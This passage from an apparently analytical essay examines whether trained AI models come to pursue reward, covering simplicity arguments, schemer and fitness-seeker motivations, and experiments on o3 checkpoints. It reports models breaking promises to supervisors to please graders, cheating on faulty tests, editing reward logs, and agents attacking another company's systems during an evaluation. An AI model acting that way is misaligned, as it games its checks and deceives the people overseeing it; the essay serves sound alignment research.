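Such functions need not have short programs. Recognising a face probably takes a long program, yet networks learn to do it well. Conversely, one line of code can check whether a string of 100 binary digits contains an odd number of ones, but networks are notoriously bad at learning this rule from examples, partly because a network that uses only 99 of the digits does no better than guessing.

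In the earlier count, the camera hypothesis was two bits shorter than the box hypothesis. But suppose a network already keeps track of the number on the box because this helps it with other tasks. Training might need only a small change to make the network act on that number, and a larger one to make it act on what the camera records, so the network would probably learn the box rule first. As long as both rules earn the same reward, training would do little to replace one with the other. In a network that already tracks cameras closely, the order could be reversed.

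Nobody has a formula for converting bits of program length into ease of training. A gap of thousands of bits between two rules may still be a rough guide to which is easier to learn, because it usually means the network lacks a concept and would have to build it. A gap of two bits, or even twenty, is almost no help in predicting which rule a network will learn.

Language models complicate Turner's account because they are usually trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore already be present for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner mentions this case but does not analyse it.

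### Recent appeals to simplicity

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) starts from the same tie Turner describes. Three kinds of motivation could all earn the highest possible reward in training. An AI could be a *fitness-seeker*, which pursues reward or something else closely linked to whether training preserves its motivations. It could be a *schemer*, which has some long-term goal and earns reward in order to gain influence later. Or it could have a patchwork of narrower motivations that together produce the right behaviour. The essay says the outcome then depends on "implicit priors", its term for all influences other than selection for behaviour.

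Simplicity is one of these influences, but the essay measures it in parameters. A single motivation that works in every context might take fewer parameters to represent than a patchwork of motivations. The essay also lists how long different kinds of reasoning take, what the model learned before reinforcement learning, and the order in which training shapes its motivations. For example, a model that gets caught cheating a few times early on may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have been rewarded.

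The essay also explains, without appealing to simplicity, why training might not produce the motivation that developers intend. If some of the tests for a coding task are wrong, code that passes them earns more reward than code that does what the developers wanted, so training pushes against the intended motivation. This is a version of the evidential claim, with a faulty test in place of the operator who hits the wrong key.

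Training can also distinguish between points along the reward channel. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards, and it edits the file. Training won't strengthen this motivation unless the edit also changes the number that the training algorithm uses.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) appeals more directly to simplicity. It describes reward-seeking as "a simple goal that doesn't require any unnecessary instrumental reasoning". A schemer has to work out that earning reward serves its long-term goal, while a reward-seeker can skip that step. But several neighbouring goals also avoid that step. An AI might want high reward for the whole task, only the share of reward that training credits to its current action, or to be deployed by developers regardless of its reward. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, the first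 two goals lead to the same behaviour.

Developers could try to distinguish some of these goals with what the essay calls an honest test. They would truthfully offer an AI control of its own training process inside an isolated computer and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. An AI that cared only about its current reward should accept, even if this meant nobody would deploy it, while one that wanted deployment should decline. The test resembles the sheet of paper in front of the camera, except that here the developers learn from the result. It fails if the AI doesn't believe the offer.

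Both essays use simplicity mainly to compare a single goal with a patchwork, or a reward-seeker with a schemer. Neither uses it to rank reward above the intended rule. "Do what the developers want" is also a single goal that applies everywhere and needs no long-term plan, so it should get about as much credit as reward-seeking. It might get more, since the December 2025 essay notes that developers can make their intentions very salient to the model.

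*Physics of RL* (March 2026) uses a toy model to suggest how training could make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out unlikely. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning competes with behaviour that earns reward without any thought of reward. More varied training can compensate for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. When training variety and starting probability are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it loses is nearly a straight line. Turner's essay had anticipated part of this by suggesting that training on both mazes and sonnets might reinforce thoughts about reward in both tasks, but maze-solving habits only in mazes.

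A straight line on such a plot means that each halving of the starting probability multiplies the required variety by a constant factor. If that factor were two (an invented figure), a ten-bit disadvantage would require about a thousand times as much variety. For an ideal Bayesian agent, by contrast, no amount of undisturbed experience would make up the ten bits. But the toy model doesn't compare quite the same alternatives as the familiar argument. Varied training would also reinforce a general habit of doing what the developers want, as long as that habit earned the same reward.

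### Do current models pursue reward?

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes the misalignment of current models as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that agents which attacked another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to learn how the evaluation was scored. This shows that agents investigate the source of their score, as Cohen expected. It does not show that they did so because some hypothesis about that source was short.

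In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly whether a model follows its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, or the people it works for. The model's ordinary behaviour can't show which it follows when the grader rewards what those people want. Telling the model that the grader rewards something else is unreliable too, because a capable model may recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

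They therefore took two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The models were checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

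A second experiment used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over that of users or developers as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preference changed comparatively little. The models were therefore not just becoming more likely to follow whichever authority the documents described.

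Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that someone else had trained to cheat on tests for reward. These versions shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results are evidence against the view that reward has little influence on what trained models pursue, but they don't refute Turner's claim that agents won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for itself from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. They also treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context, so a model may reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The models in these experiments were trying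 to satisfy the grader, which is different from overwriting the memory cell that holds its verdict.

Description length alone doesn't easily explain the growth during training. If a model's two hypotheses and their lengths had stayed fixed, and both hypotheses had always predicted the same rewards, more training wouldn't have changed the odds between them. Højmark and colleagues suggest that tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, so further training makes models more likely to discover it and rely on it. Some graders may also have rewarded behaviour that the developers didn't want, which would be direct evidence against the intended rule. Or the late checkpoint may have understood graders better, which would have made a hypothesis about them shorter. Only this last explanation involves description length, and the experiments weren't designed to separate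 it from the other two.
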